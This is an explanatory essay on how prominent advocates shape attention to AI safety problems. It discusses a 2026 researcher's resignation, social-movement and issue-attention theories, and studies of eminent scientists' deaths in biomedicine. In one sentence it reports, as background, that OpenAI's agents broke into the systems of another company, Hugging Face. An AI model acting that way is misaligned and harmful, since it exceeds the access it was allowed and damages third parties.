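# How prominent individual advocates shape attention to AI safety issues

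## What is meant by a prominent advocate, by attention and by progress

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its literature prioritizes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that emphasis even in sources whose opening definitions sound general. Research in the field is divided into problems, and several of these are associated with one or two well-known people, such as the person who first described the problem or who runs the best-known team working on it. People in the field disagree about how much work on these problems depends on those people, and whether it would shrink if they left.

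The problems differ widely in kind. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what goes on inside a trained model, whose workings nobody wrote by hand or can simply read off. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too long or difficult for them to check directly. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it would mean for any reasoning system to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions. Model welfare concerns whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, and what their developers should do if so.

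The field began with a few writers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A centre at the University of Cambridge followed in 2012. The field grew slowly for some years. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), no known technical research agenda discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. By the count in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The large AI companies now have safety teams, and the British and American governments have institutes for the subject.

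### Prominence

An advocate is a person who presses, in public or inside an organisation, for work on a particular problem. Some writers call this person a "champion". Prominence is how widely people know and listen to the advocate, and it varies by audience. A mathematician whom every specialist reads may be unknown to journalists, and a team leader may have great influence in one company and none outside it.

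Advocates can also become prominent after the event that their prominence is supposed to explain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had barely any online presence and was not a major figure even among safety advocates in San Francisco. Within days he was "a face of AI safety". If researchers listed the field's famous people in October and then looked at which of them had drawn attention to it, they would include Coxon and wrongly assume that he was prominent before he resigned.

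### Attention, and why it is not progress

Attention means the papers, staff, money, news coverage, searches or political time that a problem receives. These do not rise and fall together, so a claim that somebody "drew attention" to a problem is vague unless the writer specifies whose attention they mean.

The obvious measures among researchers are the numbers of papers and people, but even papers are hard to count. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a narrower definition of safety to reclassify 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had already sorted. The two classifications agreed fairly well on ethics, but only 27.3% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety kept that label. Another 31.0% were classed as reliability, which covers robustness, verification and explaining model behaviour, and 32.1% as general machine learning, where "safe" often has a different technical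 sense. Both definitions are defensible, but if an advocate brought a hundred people into interpretability, the count of safety papers would rise a great deal under the broad definition and might barely change under the narrow one.

Inside a laboratory, attention means staff, computing power and a say in what the company releases. Outsiders see little of this. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president. That could mean that safety work now reaches every research team, or that no senior person now works only on safety. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power were devoted to safety before and after the merger.

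Public attention shows up in news, searches and polls, and people can be concerned about an issue without making it a priority. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a newsletter review of the weeks after Coxon's resignation, reports figures from the pollster David Shor. The importance American voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Political attention depends on legislators' time, which is scarce. The same newsletter quotes Nate Soares, MIRI's president, as saying that he had arranged to meet one member of Congress and about six came through the room with basic questions.

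Progress, unlike attention, is a result on the problem itself, such as a method that works, a question settled or a rule adopted. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* counted over 170 million views of Coxon's post and found AI risk "suddenly a mainstream topic", but judged it unlikely that Congress would pass any AI legislation before the new year. Hearings and meetings may lead to a law later, but until then they count as attention. Similarly, forty new papers on scalable oversight can leave people no better able to supervise a capable system. Attention might even set a problem back. 80,000 Hours mentions critics who hold that the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development.

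### Four ways a person can matter

The simplest way to contribute to progress is to do the work. One person's work matters more when few others are doing it, and in AI safety there are often very few. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of who works on what, estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time researchers work on one branch of scalable oversight, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. If all researchers were equally productive, which they are not, one departure would reduce the effort by half if there were 2 of them and by a twentieth if there were 20.

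A person can also direct what others work on without doing much of that work. The standard example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that listed five research problems, including scalable oversight. Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. A list like that guides graduate students who need a topic, and continues to do so even if its writers leave the field.

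Money and positions give people more direct influence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Cambridge centre, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes both in its chronology. Neither man had to publish research to have this influence. The same is true of whoever approves grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and of the heads of laboratory teams. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a single name beside most of Anthropic's safety teams, including Olah for interpretability, Leike for scalable alignment and Fish for model welfare. A person or organisation in such a position is a gatekeeper, whose decisions determine whether others can work on a problem at all.

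Prominent advocates can also make a topic respectable. Careful researchers avoid some topics for fear of looking foolish, and a person of high standing can change that just by being seen to take them seriously. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who had all made their names in physics, joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell in writing a widely noticed article on the dangers of AI. The same mechanism can be seen in Anthropic's work on model welfare. According to Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI welfare question*, Anthropic's programme turned a largely theoretical matter into a distinct research question at a leading developer. When Anthropic announced the programme, its *Exploring model welfare* cited a report by David Chalmers and others, and described Chalmers as "arguably the best-known and most respected living philosopher of mind". That description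 adds nothing to the report's argument, but readers can infer from it that the subject is safe to discuss.

It is less clear how much respectability helps a field grow. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community", with no independent conference, "despite" endorsements from Russell and Bostrom. Seven years after the physicists' article, famous supporters had not made the field large. It might have been even smaller without them, and claims about the effect of such supporters are hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

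### What would have happened anyway

An advocate's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the advocate had been absent or had not acted. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which is called the counterfactual.

Suppose researchers publish 20 papers a year on a problem. A famous scientist begins advocating for work on it, and three years later they publish 60 a year. Over the same period, the whole field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 3,000, so the problem's share stays at 2%. If the problem would have kept pace with the field anyway, the scientist had no effect on the number of papers, even though it tripled.

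But keeping pace is itself an assumption, and the same two counts, 20 and 60, also fit other explanations. Perhaps the newcomers were all heading for other topics and the problem would have stayed at 20, in which case the effect is 40 papers a year. Or perhaps the scientist's fame helped the whole field to grow. If the field, and the problem with it, would otherwise only have doubled, the problem would have reached 40, and the scientist added 20 papers to it and 1,000 to the field, even though the problem's share stayed at 2%. The extra papers may also have come from people who would otherwise have worked on a neighbouring safety problem, in which case that problem lost the papers this one gained.

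A rise in attention credited to an advocate has three other possible explanations. Better AI systems or an accident may have raised attention anyway, the advocate may have joined an issue that was already gaining attention, or reporters may have needed someone to name in a story they were going to write anyway.

Coxon's resignation supports the rival explanation, that events drive attention, because others had said much the same before him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and drew about 1 million. Geoffrey Hinton, far better known than any of them, had given a similar warning on leaving Google in 2023. Coxon was the least prominent of the four, so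 if prominence drove attention, he should have received the least. But the setting had changed by the time he resigned. Polls showed majorities against the rapid building of data centres, and that summer OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had dried out by the time Coxon resigned.

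The comparison is only suggestive, because the messages differed (Sharma wrote of a world in peril from AI and other things) and senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg also allows for luck, since a post can take off because of its timing or who shared it first. Favorable conditions and an individual advocate can both contribute to the attention an issue gets. It is unclear how soon someone else would have had a similar effect, but with hundreds of researchers holding similar views, it might not have taken long.

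In the data, an advocate who joins a rising issue looks almost exactly like one who raised it. Days after Coxon's post, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public attention as surging after the resignation and then growing further because of those calls. That is probably right, but the debate was already loud when the executives spoke, so a chart of searches with their statements marked on it would exaggerate their influence. Lambert suspects some politicians of simply following the crowd. Scientists can also join a rising issue, though less visibly. When a researcher takes up a problem just as it becomes tractable and the papers multiply, it is very hard to tell whether the researcher influenced the field or had good judgement about what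 to work on.

Reporters find it hard to explain a technical dispute among thousands of people without focusing on a few individuals. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) presents the debate to American radio audiences as a guide to "who's who", illustrated with six faces. Hindustan Times described Coxon as "one of hundreds just like him". He had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and people at safety nonprofits quickly passed his words on, so reporters already had a person to build the story around. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the coverage hardly asked what qualified a junior researcher to speak for the science, and cites the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". To the extent that reporters' need for characters explains the coverage, a count of how often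 a name appears in the news measures journalistic habits and is weak evidence of what the person caused.

People do put numbers on counterfactuals, and it is worth seeing where the numbers come from. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a staff of seven, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, the reasoning goes, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The multiplication is sound, but the 10% is a supposition, and it does all the work: at 1% the answer is about 10 careers and at 50% nearly 500. There is a survey behind the broader claim that recruiting built the field, in which over 60% of several hundred respondents named a specific project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. People can sincerely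 name such a factor and still be people who would have arrived by another road. (80,000 Hours also runs projects of this kind, and it does grant that better language models account for some of the growth.)

Finally, what happens after an advocate leaves may not show how much influence the advocate had. Suppose the invented scientist caused the whole rise from 20 papers to 60, and then leaves. If the scientist's own group wrote most of the extra 40, the count may fall back towards 20. But if the scientist left behind students, funded posts and a topic that researchers are no longer embarrassed to study, the count may stay at 60 for years, and an observer who looked only at the departure would wrongly conclude that the scientist had never mattered. A fall after a departure is also hard to interpret, because people often leave when their work is already losing support. Heidecke's exit from OpenAI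 coincided with the merger of safety into research, so a later change in the company's safety work could result from his departure, the reorganisation, or whatever led to both.

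## What theories of social movements and issue champions predict

Sociologists, political scientists and management scholars have made several predictions about how attention to a problem changes when an advocate arrives or leaves, drawing on religious sects, lobbying groups, firms and university departments. These predictions help in deciding beforehand what kind of change to look for. Some of them conflict. Others only seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of attention. For example, a theory about what voters care about may not apply to what researchers work on.

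### How a new line of research starts

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) offer the account closest to a research field like AI safety. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, they treat changes in what scholars study as a kind of social movement. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a group effort to pursue a line of research that other people in the field resist. If nobody objects to a topic, people can work on it without a movement.

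They offered four propositions about what makes an outcome more likely, other things being equal. One is that movements are more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, and established scholars are better placed to take that risk. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, gives the example of Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the leading sociologist Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. Well-connected younger scholars can also lead movements, but they have less protection if the movement fails.

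The other three propositions concern what helps a movement succeed. A movement does better when it has access to resources such as jobs, research money, places to publish and intellectual prestige. It also does better when its members regularly meet possible recruits in laboratories, at conferences and above all in departments that train graduate students. Finally, members have to present their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field. For instance, an engineer who takes pride in building reliable systems may welcome a research topic described as a reliability problem but ignore it if it is described as a threat to humanity.

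In this theory, high status therefore matters mainly at the start, because a prominent advocate raises the chance that a movement begins. Jobs, recruits and framing then determine how far it goes, although an eminent advocate can help with these too. The effect of an advocate's departure should depend on timing. If students can learn the subject only in the advocate's laboratory, recruitment stops when it closes. Once former students run groups at ten universities, the founder can retire with little effect on the number of papers.

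Frickel and Gross strengthened their analysis by including failed movements. If they had looked only at successes, they might have found an eminent critic behind each one and missed that just as many eminent critics had failed. The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that the theory lists favourable conditions but only sketches how they produce their effects, so calling it a "general theory" overstates what it explains. The propositions are also hard to refute with a single case, because a movement can succeed without a condition that only makes success more likely.

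People working on AI safety took an interest in this theory early, when the field was still very small. In July 2014 MIRI, one of the field's first organisations, published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Frickel by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. Muehlhauser summarised the four propositions and asked who could use such research to solve practical problems. The interview does not mention AI, and it is not evidence that MIRI went on to apply the theory.

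Frickel said one could read the theory as something like a recipe for collective action by experts, though the recipe was "still under development". In his view, new ideas win in science because their champions organise support, build alliances and defeat rivals, not because the ideas are the best. His example was climate change, where scientists had good data and a theory to explain them, but opponents of climate policy organised first and blocked it.

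He said that a case study gives rich detail about one movement but does not produce general knowledge and reveals little about the political and institutional conditions in which movements arise. He wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, and data on whether new fields appear in waves, as protests do. Social psychology and criminology both took shape in the 1930s, for example, and universities began degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If new fields come in waves, their founders owe part of their success to conditions they shared with other founders, and a biography of one founder would hardly reveal this.

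Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson (2015), in *The Organization of Expert Activism*, point out that experts who work for social movements are often barely visible, which makes them hard to identify and study. A history based on well-known advocates will therefore tend to credit them with work that less visible colleagues did.

### Money and issue entrepreneurs

Frickel and Gross draw part of their account of resources from an older theory of political movements. In the 1970s most American sociologists explained movements by the grievances of the people who joined them. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, noted that several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they took part. They proposed assuming that any society has enough discontent to support a movement, and explaining the movement's growth by the money and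 labour available to it. For some purposes they also assumed that "issue entrepreneurs" and organisations could define or even create the grievance.

Their example is Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised older Americans to lobby for it, but only after the bill was before Congress. Older people had needed help with medical bills for years without forming such groups, so need alone cannot explain why the groups appeared when they did.

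McCarthy and Zald distinguish people who agree with a movement's aims from people who give it time or money. The givers may include "conscience constituents", who will not benefit directly. These tend to be richer than the beneficiaries, and the more money such sympathisers have to spare, the more organisations will form to pursue their cause. On this account, a pool of wealthy sympathisers attracts an entrepreneur to organise them. This implies that if the money was there first, somebody else would probably have come forward to use it without that entrepreneur, although McCarthy and Zald do not test this.

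They treat fame as a form of advertising. They write that the actress Jane Fonda and the paediatrician Benjamin Spock lent their names to the peace movement much as athletes lend theirs to consumer products. A famous name makes an organisation credible to donors who know it only through the post and the news. But these donors have no friends in the organisation to keep them loyal, and their gifts vary with their mood and how much money they have, like spending on inessential goods. So an advocate who brings in thousands of distant admirers may bring in an unreliable income. Older organisations with experienced staff should last longer through a decline. A large movement also offers people whole careers, so they can move between organisations without leaving the cause.

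If attention to an issue depends mainly on funding, a famous advocate's departure should matter little as long as the funders remain. It should matter more if the advocate's name attracted the donations. The effects of fame and funding are hard to separate because each can lead to the other. Cases with only one of the two are more informative, such as a celebrated researcher with no funding or an obscure one with a large grant.

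McCarthy and Zald call their theory partial, and they based it mostly on left-wing American organisations. A graduate reading list for *Soc 924* at the University of Wisconsin–Madison calls some of the theory's hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful.

### Timing and the decline of public interest

Governments can deal with only a few problems at a time. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from this limit and cites the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) remains the standard account of how problems get onto the government's agenda. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American federal government about health and transport policy, and described three largely separate processes, or "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as needing action, perhaps after an accident.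 In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. In the politics stream, elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups change what politicians are willing to do.

Occasionally, problems, policies and politics come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur, who has invested time and reputation in a proposal, can then present it as the solution to the current problem. Before the window opens, the entrepreneur gets specialists used to the idea. Once open, the window soon closes because politicians lose interest or decide they have already acted.

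The same effort should then have very different results at different times. An advocate who promotes a proposal for nine years without success and retires a year before an accident will look far less effective than a successor who has the same proposal ready after it. An advocate's departure should do the most damage just before or during a policy window, especially if nobody else has a proposal ready. Even a well-timed advocate may only get a policy onto the agenda, and Signé treats why governments never adopt some of those policies as a separate question.

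The economist Anthony Downs (1972) was more pessimistic about the public, describing an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, a problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Then dramatic events cause sudden alarm and enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would require, which can include financial sacrifices by large groups and a reordering of society, according to a summary by Simonpoli (2023). Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, and the rest get bored. By then, a newer issue has usually begun to compete for their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, apart from brief returns of interest.

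This sequence can occur even if the advocate stays and makes no mistakes. Downs also noticed that conditions are usually worse before the public becomes alarmed than when it does, which weakens the idea that attention simply follows the size of a problem. He thought that only some issues go through the cycle, and that the likely ones harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. Some technologies may never cause much alarm. Nisbet (2006) examined 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology in two leading American newspapers and sought to explain why the subject was so much less controversial in the United States than elsewhere.

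Downs wrote that programmes and organisations founded during a period of public enthusiasm usually outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Guy Peters and Hogwood, 1985) measured policy activity by changes in the organisation of the American federal government. It found that this activity also ran in cycles, and was highest during the peak of public concern or just after it. Agencies may therefore be growing while voters are already losing interest, so falling search figures do not show that official attention has also fallen.

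### Gatekeepers

An advocate may also have to persuade one particular organisation before any others will listen. In *"Lost" Causes*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied this among groups that campaign on human rights and the conduct of war, using surveys, focus groups and the groups' websites. Carpenter concluded that access to the network affects how much influence an organisation has over the ranking of issues. The groups' leaders judge a proposed issue both on its merits and on its connections to other organisations, people and issues.

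One of her cases is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, advocates lobbied well-known organisations such as Human Rights Watch between 2004 and 2012, but these organisations paid the issue little attention. When Human Rights Watch took the lead, other groups that had avoided the subject joined readily. The weapons did not yet exist, and the public had barely heard of them. If groups chose issues by public concern, they would have chosen pilotless drones instead, and if they chose by harm already alleged, they would have chosen depleted uranium munitions.

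If gatekeepers matter this much, an advocate's work should have almost no visible effect for years, then a sudden one when a central organisation adopts the issue. The respect of a few people inside that organisation would be more useful than public fame. In AI safety, the respect of the main funder or the heads of laboratory teams should matter in the same way. Losing the advocate before adoption could make the issue disappear without anyone having considered and rejected it. This is less likely after adoption, because the organisation has committed its own staff and reputation.

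The case is limited as evidence because military technology and the debate about drones also changed between 2004 and 2012. Either change could have led Human Rights Watch to act and made the other groups more receptive. Separating these causes would require comparing similar issues that gatekeepers adopted at different times or never adopted.

### Champions inside a firm, and what happens after a leader

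Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, argued in "Champions for Radical New Inventions" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1963) that a radically new idea dies inside a company unless someone champions it. In his view, such an idea meets resistance because it threatens existing products, budgets and skills, and official procedures favour what the firm already does. The champion therefore has to promote it informally, through personal contacts, and risk his or her standing on an invention that may well fail.

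His champion needs prestige within the firm but may be unknown outside it. A champion's arrival should save a project that managers would otherwise have cancelled. A champion's departure should end a project that still depends on favours and borrowed staff, but do much less harm once the project has a regular budget or makes money. Anyone who traces a successful invention backwards will find somebody who pushed for it, so testing whether champions make the difference requires counting the inventions that failed despite a champion and those that succeeded without much of one.

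When a champion leaves, other people may leave too. Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni (2020) review research which found that employees experience the same supervisor's departure differently depending on how good their relationship with that supervisor was, and that this affects whether they also leave. They also noted that there was little evidence on how such departures affect turnover across a whole unit. A research team could lose several of its best people after its head resigns, or it could lose hardly anyone.

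Max Weber's older and more general account of charisma, in *Economy and Society* (1922), distinguishes charismatic authority from both traditional authority and authority based on rules and offices. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a person has extraordinary gifts, and the leader must keep succeeding to sustain that belief. Because the authority belongs to the person rather than to an office, the leader cannot simply hand it over to a successor.

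This creates a crisis when the leader dies or leaves. The followers want their community to continue, and the leader's assistants want to keep their positions and incomes. They may look for someone with similar gifts, accept a successor whom the leader named, or agree that whoever holds a certain office has the authority. Over time they introduce salaries, rules of appointment and a division of work. Weber calls this change routinisation. A movement that never routinises should break up or shrink when its leader goes. But the theory does not apply to every prominent person. The head of a laboratory team whose colleagues obey because of the job title has official authority, and the firm can appoint a replacement.

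Even successful routinisation may change what a group does. According to Haveman and Khaire (2004), a firm's identity is more closely tied to its founder than to later managers, and strategies often change after founders leave, partly because successors typically come from outside. A research institute could likewise keep all its staff after its founder leaves but stop working on the problem it was set up to address. Its staff count would then be a misleading measure of attention to that problem.

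### Who gets the credit

Robert Merton's "The Matthew Effect in Science" (1968) gives a reason to be suspicious of any record that makes famous people look important. Merton, a sociologist of science, drew largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. He argued that when eminent and little-known scientists work together or make the same discovery independently, the eminent ones receive too much credit and the others too little. Scientists cannot read everything, so they use familiar names to decide what to read. Well-known scientists therefore gain more readers and more recognition, which brings them better students and more money and makes their next paper easier to write and more likely to be noticed.

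Suppose a famous laboratory and an unknown one publish the same result in the same month, and the famous laboratory's paper receives 90 citations while the other receives 10. Science would have had the result that month without the famous laboratory, so its work added nothing to progress except a second confirmation. Its contribution to attention is harder to determine, because it depends on how many of the 90 papers that cited it would otherwise have cited the unknown laboratory. The contribution could range from zero, if all of them would have, to 90 citations, if none would have.

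Merton thought the Matthew effect could be useful to science, though unfair to individuals, because an eminent name can help an important finding spread quickly. On this view, a prominent advocate's arrival brings more readers to work of the same quality, and a departure reduces the readership of work on a problem more than it reduces the supply of results. That holds only if others are doing similar work, which may not be the case when a problem has only two researchers.

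### Where the theories conflict

Downs and Schön differ most clearly on what happens when an advocate stays with an issue. Downs would expect public interest to fall anyway, once people see how much solving the problem would cost. Schön's argument implies that a persistent champion can keep an unpopular project going. They could both be right, since Downs wrote about the public and Schön about firms, and a laboratory can keep funding work that newspapers no longer cover. Their theories would conflict only if a company's support for a project depended on public interest in it.

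The disagreement about what happens when a leader departs is harder to resolve. Weber would expect the group to decline unless offices and accepted rules of succession replaced the leader. McCarthy and Zald would look first at the group's funding. An institute that lost its founder and had no agreed successor, but had five years of funding in hand, would help test the two theories. The resource theory would be better supported if the institute continued to recruit and publish as before, and Weber's if the staff quarreled and left while the money was still there.

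Theories also differ on how easily someone else could take the advocate's place. In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, Fligstein and McAdam define "social skill" as the ability to read people and situations, frame a course of action and get others to join it. They assume that this skill varies across the population, perhaps following a normal distribution. If one researcher in a hundred had enough of it to lead a new line of work, a field of 50 people would probably contain nobody suitable, and a field of 1,000 would contain about ten. An advocate could therefore have been irreplaceable when a field was small but easy to replace a decade later, once the field had grown. However, Frickel and Gross's first proposition is about high status, which is scarcer than skill because it depends on comparison with everyone else.

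The theories' separate predictions are more useful than a single story combining them, because each prediction can turn out to be wrong. In the combined story, an accident alarms the public, an entrepreneur has a proposal ready, a gatekeeper adopts it, funders pay for staff positions, and the positions remain after the public has moved on. This may often be roughly what happens, but the story fits almost any outcome, since a failure at any point can be blamed on a closed policy window or an unwilling gatekeeper.

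| Account | When a prominent advocate arrives | When the advocate leaves | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frickel and Gross | A contested line of research is more likely to start; jobs, recruits and framing then decide its growth | Large loss if the advocate ran the main recruiting site, small once others do | Movements start just as often without high-status critics |
| McCarthy and Zald | Growth only if money and staff follow | Little change while funding lasts | Work shrinks although funding is unchanged |
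| Kingdon | Little effect until a policy window opens | Most damage just before or during a window | Proposals succeed as often in quiet periods |
| Downs | Public interest rises with dramatic events and later falls | No departure needed for the fall | Interest stays high for years after the costs are plain |
| Carpenter | Little effect until a gatekeeper adopts the issue, then a jump | Serious before adoption, minor after it | Groups join steadily without waiting for a central one |
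| Weber | Followers gather around the person | Decline unless offices and rules have replaced the person | A group with neither continues unchanged |
| Merton | More readers and credit for work of the same quality | Readership falls more than results do | Equal work by unknown people gets equal notice |
| Schön | A project survives that the firm would have cancelled | The project ends if it has no regular budget | Radical projects survive as often without a champion |

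## Studies of eminent scientists in other fields

Too few famous researchers have left AI safety to show which of these theories is right. Biomedicine offers a larger sample. Hundreds of its eminent scientists have died mid-career, and databases record what they and their colleagues published. Economists have used these records to estimate how much a field changes when it loses a leading figure.

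### Why deaths are a cleaner test than job changes

A job change is a poor test of how much a scientist mattered, because scientists choose when to move and often leave when their work is already losing support. They also keep publishing after they move, perhaps with half the members of their old laboratory, so the field has not really lost them.

Sudden deaths, such as those from heart attacks, avoid most of these problems because they do not depend on whether a line of research is thriving, and they remove a person from every role at once. If research on the person's topics then changes relative to similar research elsewhere, the death is the most likely cause. Deaths after a long illness are less useful as evidence, since a dying scientist has time to prepare successors. But studies of either kind of death measure the effect of total absence, which should usually be larger than the effect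 of a resignation.

### What collaborators lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They came from a pool of 10,349 "superstars", about 5% of American academic life scientists, who qualified through citations, grants, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The 112 had written papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty. For 96% of these coauthors, the economists found a similar researcher whose superstar coauthor did not die.

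After a star's death, the coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8% relative to these matched researchers, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Output fell by about 5% even without counting papers written with the star. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. Grief would probably have had its largest effect early, so the delay makes more sense if coauthors gradually used up the star's last ideas and then had to apply for new grants without the star. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, typically run for three to five years.

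Losing a partner on current projects explains little of this. On average, a coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers did not lose significantly more than those with one or two.

Another possibility is that stars helped their coauthors through influence and connections. If so, output should have fallen most among the stars' former students and among coauthors of stars who sat on NIH grant panels or connected many otherwise separate scientists. None of these groups lost significantly more than other coauthors. But the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost roughly a tenth more of their output than the rest. Coauthors of heavily cited stars also seemed to lose more, though the evidence is weaker. Coauthors of the best-funded stars did not. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors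 had mainly lost a source of ideas, but they could not rule out every kind of patronage, such as a star speaking privately to a journal editor on a coauthor's behalf.

This does not show whether the field as a whole suffered, because the data covered only the star's coauthors. Other scientists might have published more once the star was gone.

### Who enters the field afterwards

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, therefore followed whole subfields. The title comes from a saying based on the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. They identified 452 elite life scientists, out of 12,935, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. The median age at death was 61. At least 185 of the deaths were sudden, and 229 followed a long illness.

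The economists defined a subfield around each paper on which the star was last author in the five years before the death. Life scientists reserve that position for the head of the laboratory. An algorithm in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, found other papers on the same topic by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. It did not use citations or collaborations. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had published a paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, for which the algorithm found 72 related papers. He was last author on 12 papers in that five-year period, so he contributed 12 subfields. Each subfield is very small, closer in size to a single AI safety problem than to a discipline.

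The 452 scientists yielded 3,076 subfields. The economists compared these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, matching them on the original paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations, and on the star's age. One match for the yeast paper was a paper on hepatitis C published in *Science* the same year.

The economists compared the two groups using a method called difference-in-differences, which an invented example with four numbers can illustrate:

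| | Papers a year before the death | Papers a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Subfield whose star died | 20 | 18 |
| Matched subfield whose star lived | 20 | 16 |

After the star's death, the subfield's output fell from 20 papers a year to 18. The matched subfield fell from 20 to 16 over the same period, perhaps because both topics were ageing. The estimated effect of the death is therefore an increase of two papers a year, or 12.5% more than the 16 expected without it. This assumes that the two subfields would have changed alike if both stars had lived. Nobody can observe that, but in the real data the two groups had followed similar paths up to the deaths.

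Azoulay and colleagues found that, excluding the star's own papers, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the smaller percentage rise among the others outweighed the collaborators' decline. Total output rose by about 5%, too little to distinguish clearly from no change. Both effects grew in the years after the death, and NIH grants followed the same pattern.

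The collaborators' decline is much steeper in this study than in the earlier one, probably because this study counted only papers on the star's topics. A collaborator who switched topics would register as a decline even if they were just as productive overall.

The extra papers from non-collaborators were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The number among the most-cited 1% of all papers from their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited three quarters hardly changed. Citations measure attention from other researchers, so this does not prove that the new results were better.

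Most of these papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on work from outside it. Their papers mostly added to earlier approaches without overturning them. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they were writing these papers instead of papers on other topics. To that extent, the star's death redirected researchers' attention without increasing it.

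In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues suggested that stars "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long", but added that stars were still very unlikely to be bad for science overall. The remark about staying too long does not appear in the published abstract, and the evidence for it is mixed. The increase after a star's death was largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, which fits the idea. But it came mostly from the subfields of stars who died relatively young. Little changed after the deaths of older stars, who had presumably had the longest time to overstay.

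### Why outsiders had stayed away

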